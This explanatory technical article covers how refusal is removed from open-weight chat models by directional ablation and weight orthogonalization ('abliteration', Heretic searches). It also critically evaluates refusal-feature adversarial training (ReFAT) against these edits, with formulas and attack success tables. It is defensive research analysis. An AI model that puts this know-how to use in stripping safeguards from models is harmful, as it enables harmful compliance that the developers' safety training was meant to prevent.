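# Directional ablation and weight orthogonalization against models trained with refusal-feature adversarial training or representation rerouting

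## Refusal directions and how they are removed from activations or weights

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Developers train most open-weight chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working malware, and to answer ordinary ones. A company that serves a model from its own computers can also filter inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who abuse it. A downloaded copy has none of these extra protections, so refusal training is more or less the only safeguard left, and whoever holds the copy can read every intermediate value the model computes and overwrite any weight.

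Since 2024, there has been a public way to remove refusal from chat models with little compute. In many of these models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the internal activations, and removing this direction makes the model answer most of the requests it used to refuse. The weight edit that removes it is called "abliteration". Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that Hugging Face, a public repository for model weights, hosts many models edited this way.

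Two kinds of training might protect a model. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) fine-tunes a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, pushes the activations on harmful content away from their original values. Whether either one protects against a weight edit depends on what the edit removes and how accurately the attacker located the refusal direction.

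### The residual stream and the 2024 result

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned during training. Each layer then adds two contributions to it, one from an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and one from a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the layers' contributions, and the model uses it to compute the next token.

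To find a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream activations at one layer and token position, and averages them within each set. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives the difference-in-means vector, called the refusal feature in the work on ReFAT. Dividing this vector by its length gives the refusal direction, a unit vector r.

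In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that refusal depends heavily on this one direction in 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get a candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts. The models had refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in the JailbreakBench test set, but they complied with many of them after the direction was removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the benefits of yoga.

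For the weight edit, they reported attack success rates (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that an attacked model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge model. The requests were 159 "standard behaviors" from HarmBench, another public test set. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | ASR, no attack | ASR after the edit, default system prompt | ASR after the edit, no system prompt |
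|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On Qwen 7B and 14B, the edit did about as well as GCG (79.5% and 83.5%), an attack that optimizes a separate string of text for each prompt. The edited Llama-2 70B scored only 4.4% with its default system prompt but 62.9% without it. The lower figure can be misleading, because anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but its wording can't fully explain the difference, since the Qwen models still scored 75.5% and 78.0% when Arditi and colleagues gave them the same prompt.

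The edit lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. They describe their work as an existence proof, and their method of choosing the direction relies on heuristics. The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, but the vector may well represent harm or danger.

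Removing the refusal direction increases harmful compliance less reliably in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer than in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested the removal on four such reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by a relative 5 to 30%.

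### Removing the direction while the model runs

Directional ablation removes the component of an activation along r during the computation. If h is the residual stream at some position, then

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that multiple of r from h. For example, a stream with three entries might have h = (5, 0, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Then r·h = 3, so the formula subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0), leaving h′ = (3.2, −2.4, 2). This has no component along r, since r·h′ = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. The third entry is unchanged because r's third entry is 0.

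Later layers can write the direction back in after a single subtraction, so Arditi and colleagues applied the formula after every contribution to the residual stream, in all layers and at all token positions.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, dispute the assumption that setting the component along r to zero corresponds to "no refusal". Harmless prompts may have an average component well away from zero, in which case ablation gives every activation a value that rarely occurs in normal use. Their alternative subtracts the component and adds back the harmless average. If that average were 1 in the example above, the result would be (3.8, −1.6, 2) instead of (3.2, −2.4, 2). In a model from the RWKV family, which is recurrent rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced fluent text.

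### Removing it from the weights

Ablation needs extra code every time the model runs. Weight orthogonalization changes the file once instead. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns a block's internal vector t into a contribution Wt, and the edit replaces W with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and rrᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the component along r. If the original block was about to write (5, 0, 2), the edited one writes (3.2, −2.4, 2). Whatever t is, W′t has no component along r.

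Editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect as ablating r everywhere. Let P = I − rrᵀ, so that each edited matrix is W′ = PW. The two versions of the model agree after the embedding, because ablation applies P to the embedding's output and the edited model has P built into its embedding matrix. Suppose they agree on a vector x when the next block adds Wt. Ablation turns the sum into P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt. Since x has already lost its component along r, Px = x, and the result is x + W′t, which is what the edited model computes. The next block then receives the same input in both versions, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. An attack success rate measured with ablation at run time therefore also holds for the edited model, provided the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream and uses one fixed direction.

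Many published edits don't meet those conditions. If an attacker uses a different direction at each layer, ablation at layer 10 removes that layer's direction from the whole residual stream, including what earlier layers wrote, while editing layer 10's matrices only stops layer 10 from adding more. The edit also differs from ablation if it skips some matrices, because those still write along r and later layers still read it. Bias terms, constant vectors that some models add after a matrix multiplication, need the projection too. If a bias is missed, the edited model no longer matches the ablated one, although the component left along r is the same for every prompt and so can't by itself be used to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

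Learned scaling can reintroduce the refusal direction after an edit has removed it from a block's output. Some models normalize that output and multiply each entry by its own learned factor before adding it to the stream. For example, if the edited output is (3.2, −2.4, 2) and the factors are 1, 2 and 1, the scaled vector is (3.2, −4.8, 2), and its dot product with r is −1.92. Normalization changes the size of this product but can't make it zero. Young notes that Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 all use this design. In the four models Young tested, an edit that accounted for the scaling left 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points less refusal than one that did not. In two of them it also did much more damage to general ability, so part of the gain in those two may come from a stronger edit rather than a more precise one. A model with this design can therefore look resistant to orthogonalization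 for reasons unrelated to its safety training.

Papers use "abliteration" for all of these variants and several more. The original edit includes the embedding matrix. *WRDO* (2026), a paper on weighted refusal directions, describes the edit as covering only the attention and feed-forward matrices, and Young's versions also leave the embedding matrix unchanged. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) gives the edit an adjustable strength α, which leaves a fraction 1 − α of each matrix's output along r, so only α = 1 is the full projection. Other variants remove several directions, or first remove from r the part it shares with ordinary activations. One recent method, arbitrary-rank ablation, adjusts each matrix until harmful prompts produce outputs like those of harmless prompts, without using a direction. Tools such as the open-source program Heretic search through many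 versions of an edit and keep the most effective.

Results reported for "abliteration" in different papers may not be comparable. Even repeating the same search can give a different result. Young reran ten searches on two small Qwen models with a new random seed, and the share of harmful prompts still refused changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. A ten-point improvement over the baseline in a single searched run is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

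### How an error in the estimate weakens the attack

These methods remove the direction the attacker has estimated, which may not be the one the model uses. Let u be the true direction, also of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between u and the estimate r (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles). Ablating r turns a signal su, of size s along u, into s(u − cr). The component of the result along u is s(1 − c²), which is a fraction 1 − c² of the original.

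If the estimate is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the true direction is u = (0, 1, 0), their cosine c is 0.8. Ablation then turns a signal of (0, 10, 0) into (−4.8, 3.6, 0). This leaves 0.36 of the original signal along u and changes the first entry from 0 to −4.8, which is one way an inaccurate edit does collateral damage. At c = 0.95, only about a tenth of the signal would remain. At c = 0.1, the fraction is 0.99, so the ablation has almost no effect. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so a very inaccurate estimate is about as useful as a random vector.

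The formula gives the amount of signal that survives, but the refusal rate need not fall in proportion. A model might refuse whenever the signal passes some threshold, and 0.36 could then be more than enough to trigger refusal, or far too little.

Measured results depend strongly on how the direction is estimated. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions from 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice and requests too incomplete to answer. They ablated each direction in three models and counted how many previously refused prompts the model stopped refusing. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the best single-category direction ended refusal on 14.1% of these prompts, compared with 81.1% for a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories. In Qwen 7B, the single-category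 directions ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, and the mixture reached 87.1%. The cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6. By the formula above, removing one category's direction would leave 64 to 84% of another's, which is roughly consistent with the poor transfer.

According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), linear probes are often more precise estimators than difference-in-means. These probes are simple classifiers trained to separate the two sets of activations.

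Safety training can rotate the refusal direction. If an attacker reuses an estimate of r from the original model, its cosine similarity with the new direction may be near 0.1, and ablating it will then have little effect on the defended model's refusals, even though they still depend on a single direction. A test can't distinguish a direction that has moved from one that no longer matters without recomputing r on the defended model.

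### One direction or several

Researchers disagree about whether there is a single refusal direction, as the formula assumes. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make the main case against it in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradient descent, rather than averaged activations, to find vectors that switch refusal off when ablated and on when added. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of such vectors with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basis vectors with non-negative coefficients. The weakest directions in a cone had less effect on refusal as the cone's dimension grew, so five is only an approximate count.

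The directions in a cone could still reflect a single mechanism, even if its basis vectors are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions can change how strongly the other appears in later layers, because of the model's non-linear steps. They then looked for directions that don't affect each other in any layer when ablated, and found several that each still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose as more of these directions were removed together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction alone.

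Behavioural evidence supports the other side. When Joad and colleagues added their 11 directions to the activations instead of removing them, the choice of direction hardly affected how often the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusal to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. The style of refusal varied, from moral disapproval to a terse expression of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all adjust one shared control. Young, reviewing the dispute, adds that a many-dimensional representation of refusal doesn't prove that an attacker has to remove many dimensions.

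These findings are compatible. Refusal can occupy several dimensions even if removing one of them is enough to disable it, and this seems to be about right for the chat models of 2024. *WRDO* calls the single direction a first approximation. A defended model may be different. If training has strengthened the other dimensions, removing one direction will fail where removing four might succeed, so resistance to the first edit is little evidence of resistance to the second.

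### What the measures count

The simplest substitute for attack success rate is a count of refusals, usually made by searching answers for phrases like "I cannot". This count can be wrong in both directions, because an answer without a refusal phrase can be harmless and an answer with one can be harmful. Arditi and colleagues found both cases in their edited models. Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, used no refusal phrase and politely explained that the Earth is round. Qwen 72B opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful outline anyway. Judges can also disagree. In Young's study, the HarmBench judge rated 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusing answers as harmful, while a second judge, WildGuard, rated 55.8% of them as harmful. The choice of judge can therefore change results by about 19 points, even when no defence is being tested.

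A harm score replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a response complies with a harmful request. The StrongREJECT evaluator, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, combines a check for refusal with ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is, so a vague or useless answer scores low even if it doesn't refuse.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, normally reported as a percentage of a harmless test set. It should be reported with every attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Such a model is degenerate, meaning that it scores as safe because its answers are incoherent, evasive or blanket refusals. The RWKV model that printed nonsense under ablation would also have scored as safe. A model that is incoherent before any attack is useless to its owner, and its safety score is meaningless.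 If the model becomes incoherent only under attack, the attacker is at least left without a working copy, though a gentler edit might still produce one.

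## Refusal-feature adversarial training and its original test

ReFAT began as a defence against jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests reworded or padded so that a model answers them. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argued that these prompts work roughly as directional ablation does, by reducing the activations' component along the refusal direction until a harmful request produces activations much like those of a harmless one. If this is right, a developer can train against many kinds of jailbreak at once by ablating the direction during fine-tuning, without generating any jailbreak prompts. The model should also become resistant to ablation itself, which is the property that matters for weight edits.

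### Jailbreak prompts and the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues worked with the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They computed a refusal feature at every layer of each model from 500 harmful instructions in the public test set AdvBench and 500 ordinary ones in the instruction-tuning dataset Alpaca. They then attacked the models with 400 HarmBench requests, modified in four ways. GCG appends an optimized string, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates written by people.

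For each attack, they kept the rewritten prompts that drew a harmful answer and computed the average shift in activations from the original requests to the rewritten ones. For all four attacks and in all three models, this shift pointed against the refusal feature at all but the earliest layers. It aligned much less with a control direction computed from random splits of the same harmful and harmless instructions.

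The alignment is only partial. The scales of Yu and colleagues' plots end at a cosine of about 0.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral and 0.8 for Gemma. At a cosine of 0.5, a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction, so the attacks also change much else. They also left out the rewritten prompts that failed. The geometry alone therefore can't show that a prompt succeeds because it moves against the refusal direction.

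Their second experiment tests this by intervening. They ran the successful prompts again, but at every layer they reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests:

h′ = h − r(r·h) + ar

where a is the average of r·h over the original requests. This all but disabled the four attacks on all three models.

General scores suggest that the reset does not work simply by making the model refuse everything, even though adding the refusal direction makes chat models refuse harmless requests too. A model that refused everything would have done far worse on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers to open-ended questions out of 10. Llama-3 went from 7.24 to 7.07, Mistral from 7.02 to 6.97 and Gemma from 6.60 to 6.74. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.8 points. Some doubt remains because the table labels these rows as ablation,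 while the text says the scores come from the reset. Yu and colleagues also give no refusal rate under the reset for harmless requests that look harmful, where over-refusal would probably appear first.

So restoring the direction is enough to restore refusal. This doesn't show that every jailbreak depends on removing the direction, because a strong refusal signal might override a prompt that works in some other way. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, say that PAIR gets past refusal through the meaning of its prompts rather than through activation geometry. This is hard to reconcile with the reset experiment, which also worked on PAIR prompts, unless the restored refusal signal overrode them.

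### Whether ablation is the worst case

Adversarial training usually searches for the perturbation that does the most damage, then trains the model to behave well under it. This search takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues claim that ablating the refusal feature approximates the worst-case perturbation and can therefore replace the search.

To test this, they took every HarmBench request that a model refused when asked directly, added a vector of length 1 to the residual stream at all layers, and scored how strongly the model preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. They did this 100 times per request, 99 times with a random vector and once with one layer's refusal direction, and ranked the refusal direction among the 100 vectors by score. Only refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

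A top rank shows that the direction beats chance, but not that it is close to the worst case. For a small perturbation, the score changes roughly in proportion to the cosine between the added vector and the most damaging direction. In Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, that cosine is typically about 1/64 for a random vector and about 0.04 for the best of 99. A direction with a twentieth of the worst-case effect would therefore usually rank first. Yu and colleagues do not report comparing the refusal direction with a vector of the same length found by gradient search, which would have tested the claim directly.

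A step of length 1 is also small compared with a real ablation, which removes the whole component along r. In the last layers of Llama-3, that component's values span 20 units or more.

The printed formulas make the result even harder to interpret. The score is printed as log p(refusal) divided by log p(compliance). Both logarithms are negative, so this ratio falls as refusal becomes more likely. With −2 for refusal and −10 for compliance it is 0.2, and with the two values swapped it is 5. Subtracting the logarithms would instead give 8 and −8, which rises with refusal as intended and fits the name "log likelihood ratio" that Yu and colleagues use. The formula also adds the refusal direction, whereas ablation removes it. Read literally, a top rank means that adding the direction makes refusal more likely than adding a random vector does, which is unsurprising after the work of Arditi and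 colleagues. The result supports the claim about ablation only if both the ratio and the sign are misprints. The code would settle this, but Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, note that ReFAT has no public code release.

ReFAT can work even if some other perturbation would do more damage than removing the refusal direction. An attacker who edits weights is trying to remove that direction, and ReFAT trains the model against its removal. The weak evidence that removal does the most damage matters more for the broader claim that ReFAT protects against all attacks.

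### The training procedure

ReFAT fine-tunes a chat model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of each kind of pair.
2. On every fourth step, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts through the current model and recompute the refusal feature at each layer.
3. With probability p = 0.5, remove the refusal feature from the activations of all the harmful requests in the batch, over roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. Otherwise, leave the activations alone.
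4. Compute the refusal loss on the harmful requests and the utility loss on the harmless ones, whose activations are never ablated.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

In symbols, with x and y for a harmful request and its refusal, and u and v for a harmless request and its answer, the training minimizes L = L_refuse + L_utility, where

L_refuse = −p E[log P(y | x, ablated)] − (1 − p) E[log P(y | x)]

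L_utility = −E[log P(v | u)]

and E is the average over the training data. The first term of L_refuse is large when the ablated model gives the refusal a low probability. The second does the same for the intact model. L_utility keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so the training recomputes it every four steps. If the training kept ablating the original direction, the model could lower its loss by rotating its refusal signal into a different direction, which a new estimate would find. Recomputing largely prevents this, so the model has to learn to refuse without whatever direction the difference in means currently picks out.

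However, the loss does not require the model to stop using the refusal direction. In about half the training steps the activations are intact, so the model can refuse as before. It might therefore keep the original mechanism and learn a backup that matters only when the original is missing. An attacker who ablates one direction and then estimates a second one on the ablated model might find the backup too.

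Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless conversations from the dataset used for circuit breakers. They added 150 examples from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, with answers from Llama-3-8B. They updated only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to frozen weights. They went through the data once because further passes in preliminary trials led to overfitting and raised the average attack success rate. They tested variants on 40 AdvBench requests to choose p from four values and the ablated layers from four options.

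### Subtraction or projection

The printed loss and the text differ on the third step of ReFAT. The loss subtracts the whole refusal feature from each activation, whereas the text describes removing the refusal direction, which is the projection h − r(r·h). Anyone reimplementing ReFAT has to choose between the two.

Suppose that at some layer the component along r averages 4 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. The refusal feature then has length 3. Subtracting it moves an average harmful prompt from 4 to 1, but it moves an unusually strong one from 6 only to 3, which is still above the harmless average. Projection moves both prompts to 0, so the component along r no longer carries any information about the prompt.

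Subtraction also accumulates when repeated across layers, while projecting a second time along the same direction changes nothing. Each layer adds to the stream it receives, so a subtraction at layer 8 is still present at layer 9. If layer 9 has a similar feature and the code subtracts that too, the average value for harmful prompts goes from 1 to about −2, then to −5 at the next layer. After 25 layers it would be far outside the normal range. An implementation could avoid this build-up by subtracting from activations saved in an unablated run, but the pseudocode doesn't include such a run.

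Training probably uses projection. Yu and colleagues explain that training leaves out one term of their ablation formula, the harmless average added back after the projection, because computing it slowed training and improved the results little. This explanation makes sense only if training uses projection. Brugere and colleagues, who had to rebuild ReFAT from the paper, list an ablation strength of 1.0, which in their attack settings means full projection. In the 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues give the adapters a rank of 64 in the main text but 128 for Llama-3 and Mistral in the appendix.

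Because of the missing term, the perturbation used in training differs slightly from the test attack. Training sets the component along the refusal direction r to zero, while the test attack sets it to the harmless average. These values differ on Llama-3 because harmless prompts don't centre near zero along r. Early trials that zeroed the component noticeably degraded the model. In the Gemma 2B model that Arditi and colleagues used, the harmless values lie closer to zero, which may be why they saw no such damage. Yu and colleagues add that zeroing the component on Llama-3 doesn't necessarily stop the model from refusing. The test attack may therefore have suppressed refusal more effectively than the perturbation used in training.

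### The ablation test

For the attack, Yu and colleagues used the same formula as in the reset experiment, but with the harmless average b in place of a:

h′ = h − r(r·h) + br

They applied it to the activations while the model ran, with a separate direction for each layer. This is essentially the correction that Marshall and colleagues proposed for plain ablation. The test set had 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. Each attack success rate is an average across three judge models.

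They compared ReFAT with four other kinds of training. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but doesn't ablate the refusal feature. R2D2 trains on harmful prompts that GCG keeps re-optimizing. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses gradient search to perturb the token embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to the residual stream. For LAT, they tested a Llama-3 model that LAT's developers had already released. They have no R2D2 result for Gemma because training ran into memory and stability problems.

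| ASR under ablation (%) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 44.6 | – |
| CAT | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| LAT | 45.0 | – | – |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

Refusal training is the most informative comparison because it differs from ReFAT only in leaving out the ablation. On Llama-3, refusal training lowered attack success by 2.5 points and ReFAT lowered it by 42.9, so nearly all the gain came from ablating during training. On Gemma, refusal training lowered it by 48.6 points and ReFAT by 74.0, so some of ReFAT's apparent effect on that model came from more refusal data.

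Llama-3 with ReFAT gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests under ablation, the same rate as the original Llama-3 with no attack. The ReFAT model's rate without an attack was 7.6%, so ablation added less than 3 percentage points. ReFAT protected the other two models less, with ablation raising Mistral's rate from 5.8% to 21.1% and Gemma's from 5.2% to 18.8%. These differences are approximate because the no-attack figures come from HarmBench alone.

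The 53.3% on the undefended Llama-3 suggests that the attack was not very strong. Muhamed and colleagues later averaged 85.1% on the same model with four variants of run-time ablation, though on a different mix of requests. Even if the defence stops this version of the attack, it may fail against a stronger one.

In a few sample answers, the original Llama-3 and the ReFAT model both refused harmful requests with a stock phrase when there was no attack. Under ablation, the original model opened with an enthusiastic remark about the request and then answered it. The ReFAT model also opened playfully, but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. In these examples, ablation still changed how the trained model began its answer but didn't make it comply. Yu and colleagues didn't report MT-Bench scores for the trained models under ablation, so some of the low attack success rate may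 come from incoherent or evasive text.

### Jailbreak prompts, general ability and cost

ReFAT also lowered attack success for every kind of jailbreak prompt. The table gives the rate on the original model, followed by the rate after ReFAT.

| ASR (%) | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | HumanJailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1 → 13.3 | 29.9 → 11.5 | 2.1 → 0.9 | 7.1 → 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 → 16.6 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 |
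| Gemma-7B | 61.4 → 11.6 | 38.4 → 8.8 | 13.0 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |

The drop in GCG's success rate is probably better support for the proposed mechanism than the ranking experiment, because ReFAT used no jailbreak prompts in training. The rate fell by half or more on each model. Refusal training on the same data left it at 28.3% on Llama-3, 57.5% on Mistral and 54.7% on Gemma.

A model can resist adversarial prompts and still be vulnerable to ablation. On Llama-3, CAT held GCG's success rate to 11.8%, slightly lower than with ReFAT, but ablation succeeded 36.5% of the time. With LAT, the rates were 9.1% for GCG and 45.0% for ablation. These methods may make it harder for a prompt to push activations away from the refusal direction, which would not help when an attacker removes the direction itself. A good score against jailbreak prompts is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model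 will resist weight edits.

Some GCG prompts still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama-3. Yu and colleagues noticed that these prompts often made the model switch to another language, such as Italian, or to very colloquial English. They suspect that the harmless prompts used to compute the refusal feature were too uniform and recommend a more varied set.

ReFAT reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points on Llama-3 and Mistral and rose by 0.4 on Gemma, and MT-Bench scores fell by 0.26, 0.08 and 0.07 respectively. Compliance with 100 held-out XSTest prompts went from 97.2% to 97.6% on Llama-3, from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% on Gemma. Mistral also scored 88.4% after refusal training, so ablation doesn't seem to have caused its drop. The XSTest results probably overstate how well ReFAT preserves compliance, because the training data included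 150 examples from the same set. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions and found none for Llama-3, two for Mistral and six for Gemma.

ReFAT also takes little compute to train. Recomputing the direction takes 64 extra prompts every four steps, or 16 per step, which is half a batch of 32. ReFAT therefore needs 1.5 times as many forward passes (running the model) as ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes (computing gradients). CAT and LAT need 11 times as many of each, and R2D2 needs 2,566 times as many forward passes and 6 times as many backward passes. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT reduces compute 1,700 times relative to R2D2 and 10 times relative to CAT and LAT, but adding up their own counts of both kinds of pass gives about 1,030 and 9.

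### What the attack did not cover

Yu and colleagues never edited the weights of a ReFAT model, and their 10.4% on Llama-3 does not measure how an edited copy would behave. Run-time ablation matches a weight edit only when both remove one fixed direction everywhere, and their attack used a different direction at each layer. An edit could be less effective than their attack, because per-layer edits leave in place what earlier layers wrote. It could also be more effective, because an attacker can select the single most effective direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, while Yu and colleagues made no such selection.

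The original test also did not include weight edits found by search, removal of several directions, or repeated estimation of the refusal direction. In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues wrote that earlier work had not tested defences of this kind against repeated re-estimation or automated attacks on the weights.

The largest gap is that Yu and colleagues do not say, in the main text or the appendices, whether they re-estimated the refusal direction on each trained model before attacking it. Training recomputes the direction constantly, but for the attack they only refer back to the ablation formula, which they introduced while analysing the original models. If they reused the directions from those models, the low success rates could simply mean that training had rotated the refusal signal. If they re-estimated them, the low rates are good evidence that ReFAT models can refuse without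 the direction that difference-in-means finds.

The playful openings weakly suggest that the ablated direction was still related to refusal, since removing a completely unrelated one probably wouldn't have replaced the stock phrase. But a partly outdated direction could have had the same effect. Recomputing the direction on the trained model and repeating the test would settle the question. The recomputation would have taken Yu and colleagues only about 1,000 forward passes per model.

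## The Llama-3-8B retest with searched weight edits

In September 2026, Muhamed and colleagues ran several of the attacks missing from ReFAT's original test. They were comparing existing defences with their own, which plants decoy signals to mislead the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. On the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary directional ablation succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful requests. An automated search over weight edits succeeded on 85.3%, close to the 88.7% it reached on the undefended model.

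### Three levels of attack

The attacker in this evaluation has the defended weights and a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but has no copy of the model from before the defence and does no fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues always estimate the refusal direction on the defended model, so a low attack success rate can't be due to an outdated estimate, which was the main doubt about the original test.

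The simplest attack is one round of directional ablation, with a separate difference-in-means direction for each layer. Muhamed and colleagues tested two variants, which intervene at different points within a layer, on two sets of harmful requests (JailbreakBench and HarmBench). The 4.4% is the average of the four combinations.

A second attack repeats the estimation over eight rounds. After removing the first directions, it recomputes the difference in means on the ablated model, keeps only the part perpendicular to the directions already found, and removes old and new directions together. This could expose a backup refusal mechanism of the kind that ReFAT's loss allows.

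The third attack is the searched weight edit, made with Heretic. It is weight orthogonalization with a strength that can differ between layers. The search tries different directions and strengths, favouring edits that leave few refusals and change the model's answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. Muhamed and colleagues report whichever of the 200 trials had the highest attack success rate. A search takes 30 to 60 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

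The searched edit doesn't include the repeated attack as a special case, although they describe the three attacks as increasingly sophisticated. The repeated attack removes up to eight directions per layer from the activations, while the edit removes one direction from each matrix it changes. A model can therefore resist the repeated attack and still be vulnerable to the edit.

### Attack success and answer quality

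| ASR on Llama-3-8B (%) | Undefended | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| One round of ablation | 85.1 | 4.4 |
| Repeated re-estimation, highest of eight rounds | 73 | 60 |
| Searched weight edit | 88.7 | 85.3 |

These rates are averages over three judge models, except for the repeated attack, which only LlamaGuard-2 scored. The ReFAT model's rate under one round of ablation stayed between 3.3% and 5.5% in all four combinations. Under the searched edit, its rate was only 3.4 points below the undefended model's. Results varied by about 3 points either way when Muhamed and colleagues repeated searches with new random seeds, so this difference is weak evidence that ReFAT gives any protection against the searched edit.

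They also measured answer quality on MT-Bench after each round of the repeated attack.

| Round | Undefended: ASR (%) | Undefended: MT-Bench | ReFAT: ASR (%) | ReFAT: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 7.89 | 0 | 7.37 |
| 1 | 73 | 7.47 | 3 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 64 | 7.23 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 47 | 6.79 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 34 | 6.40 | 3 | 3.66 |
| 5 | 63 | 6.21 | 5 | 4.40 |
| 6 | 69 | 3.91 | 9 | 3.62 |
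| 7 | 69 | 6.16 | 60 | 3.46 |
| 8 | 59 | 6.02 | 46 | 4.01 |

The first round does the same thing as the single-round attack. It lowered the undefended model's MT-Bench score by 0.4 points and the ReFAT model's by 4.9, leaving the ReFAT model barely able to answer ordinary questions. The 4.4% therefore comes from a model that the attack had largely broken. This may leave an attacker without a working copy, but the 4.4% is poor evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones without the refusal direction, which is what ReFAT is meant to teach.

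Attack success stayed at 9% or below for six rounds, then jumped to 60% in the seventh. The later rounds probably remove much besides refusal, since even on the undefended model, removing more directions lowered attack success from 73% to 34% before it rose again. The jump therefore doesn't show that refusal occupies seven directions. The quality score at the jump was 3.46, and LlamaGuard-2 judges whether an answer is unsafe, not whether it would be useful to an attacker.

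To account for damage of this kind, Muhamed and colleagues define a capability-constrained attack success rate:

CC-ASR(τ) = the highest ASR among attacks that leave the model's utility at τ or above

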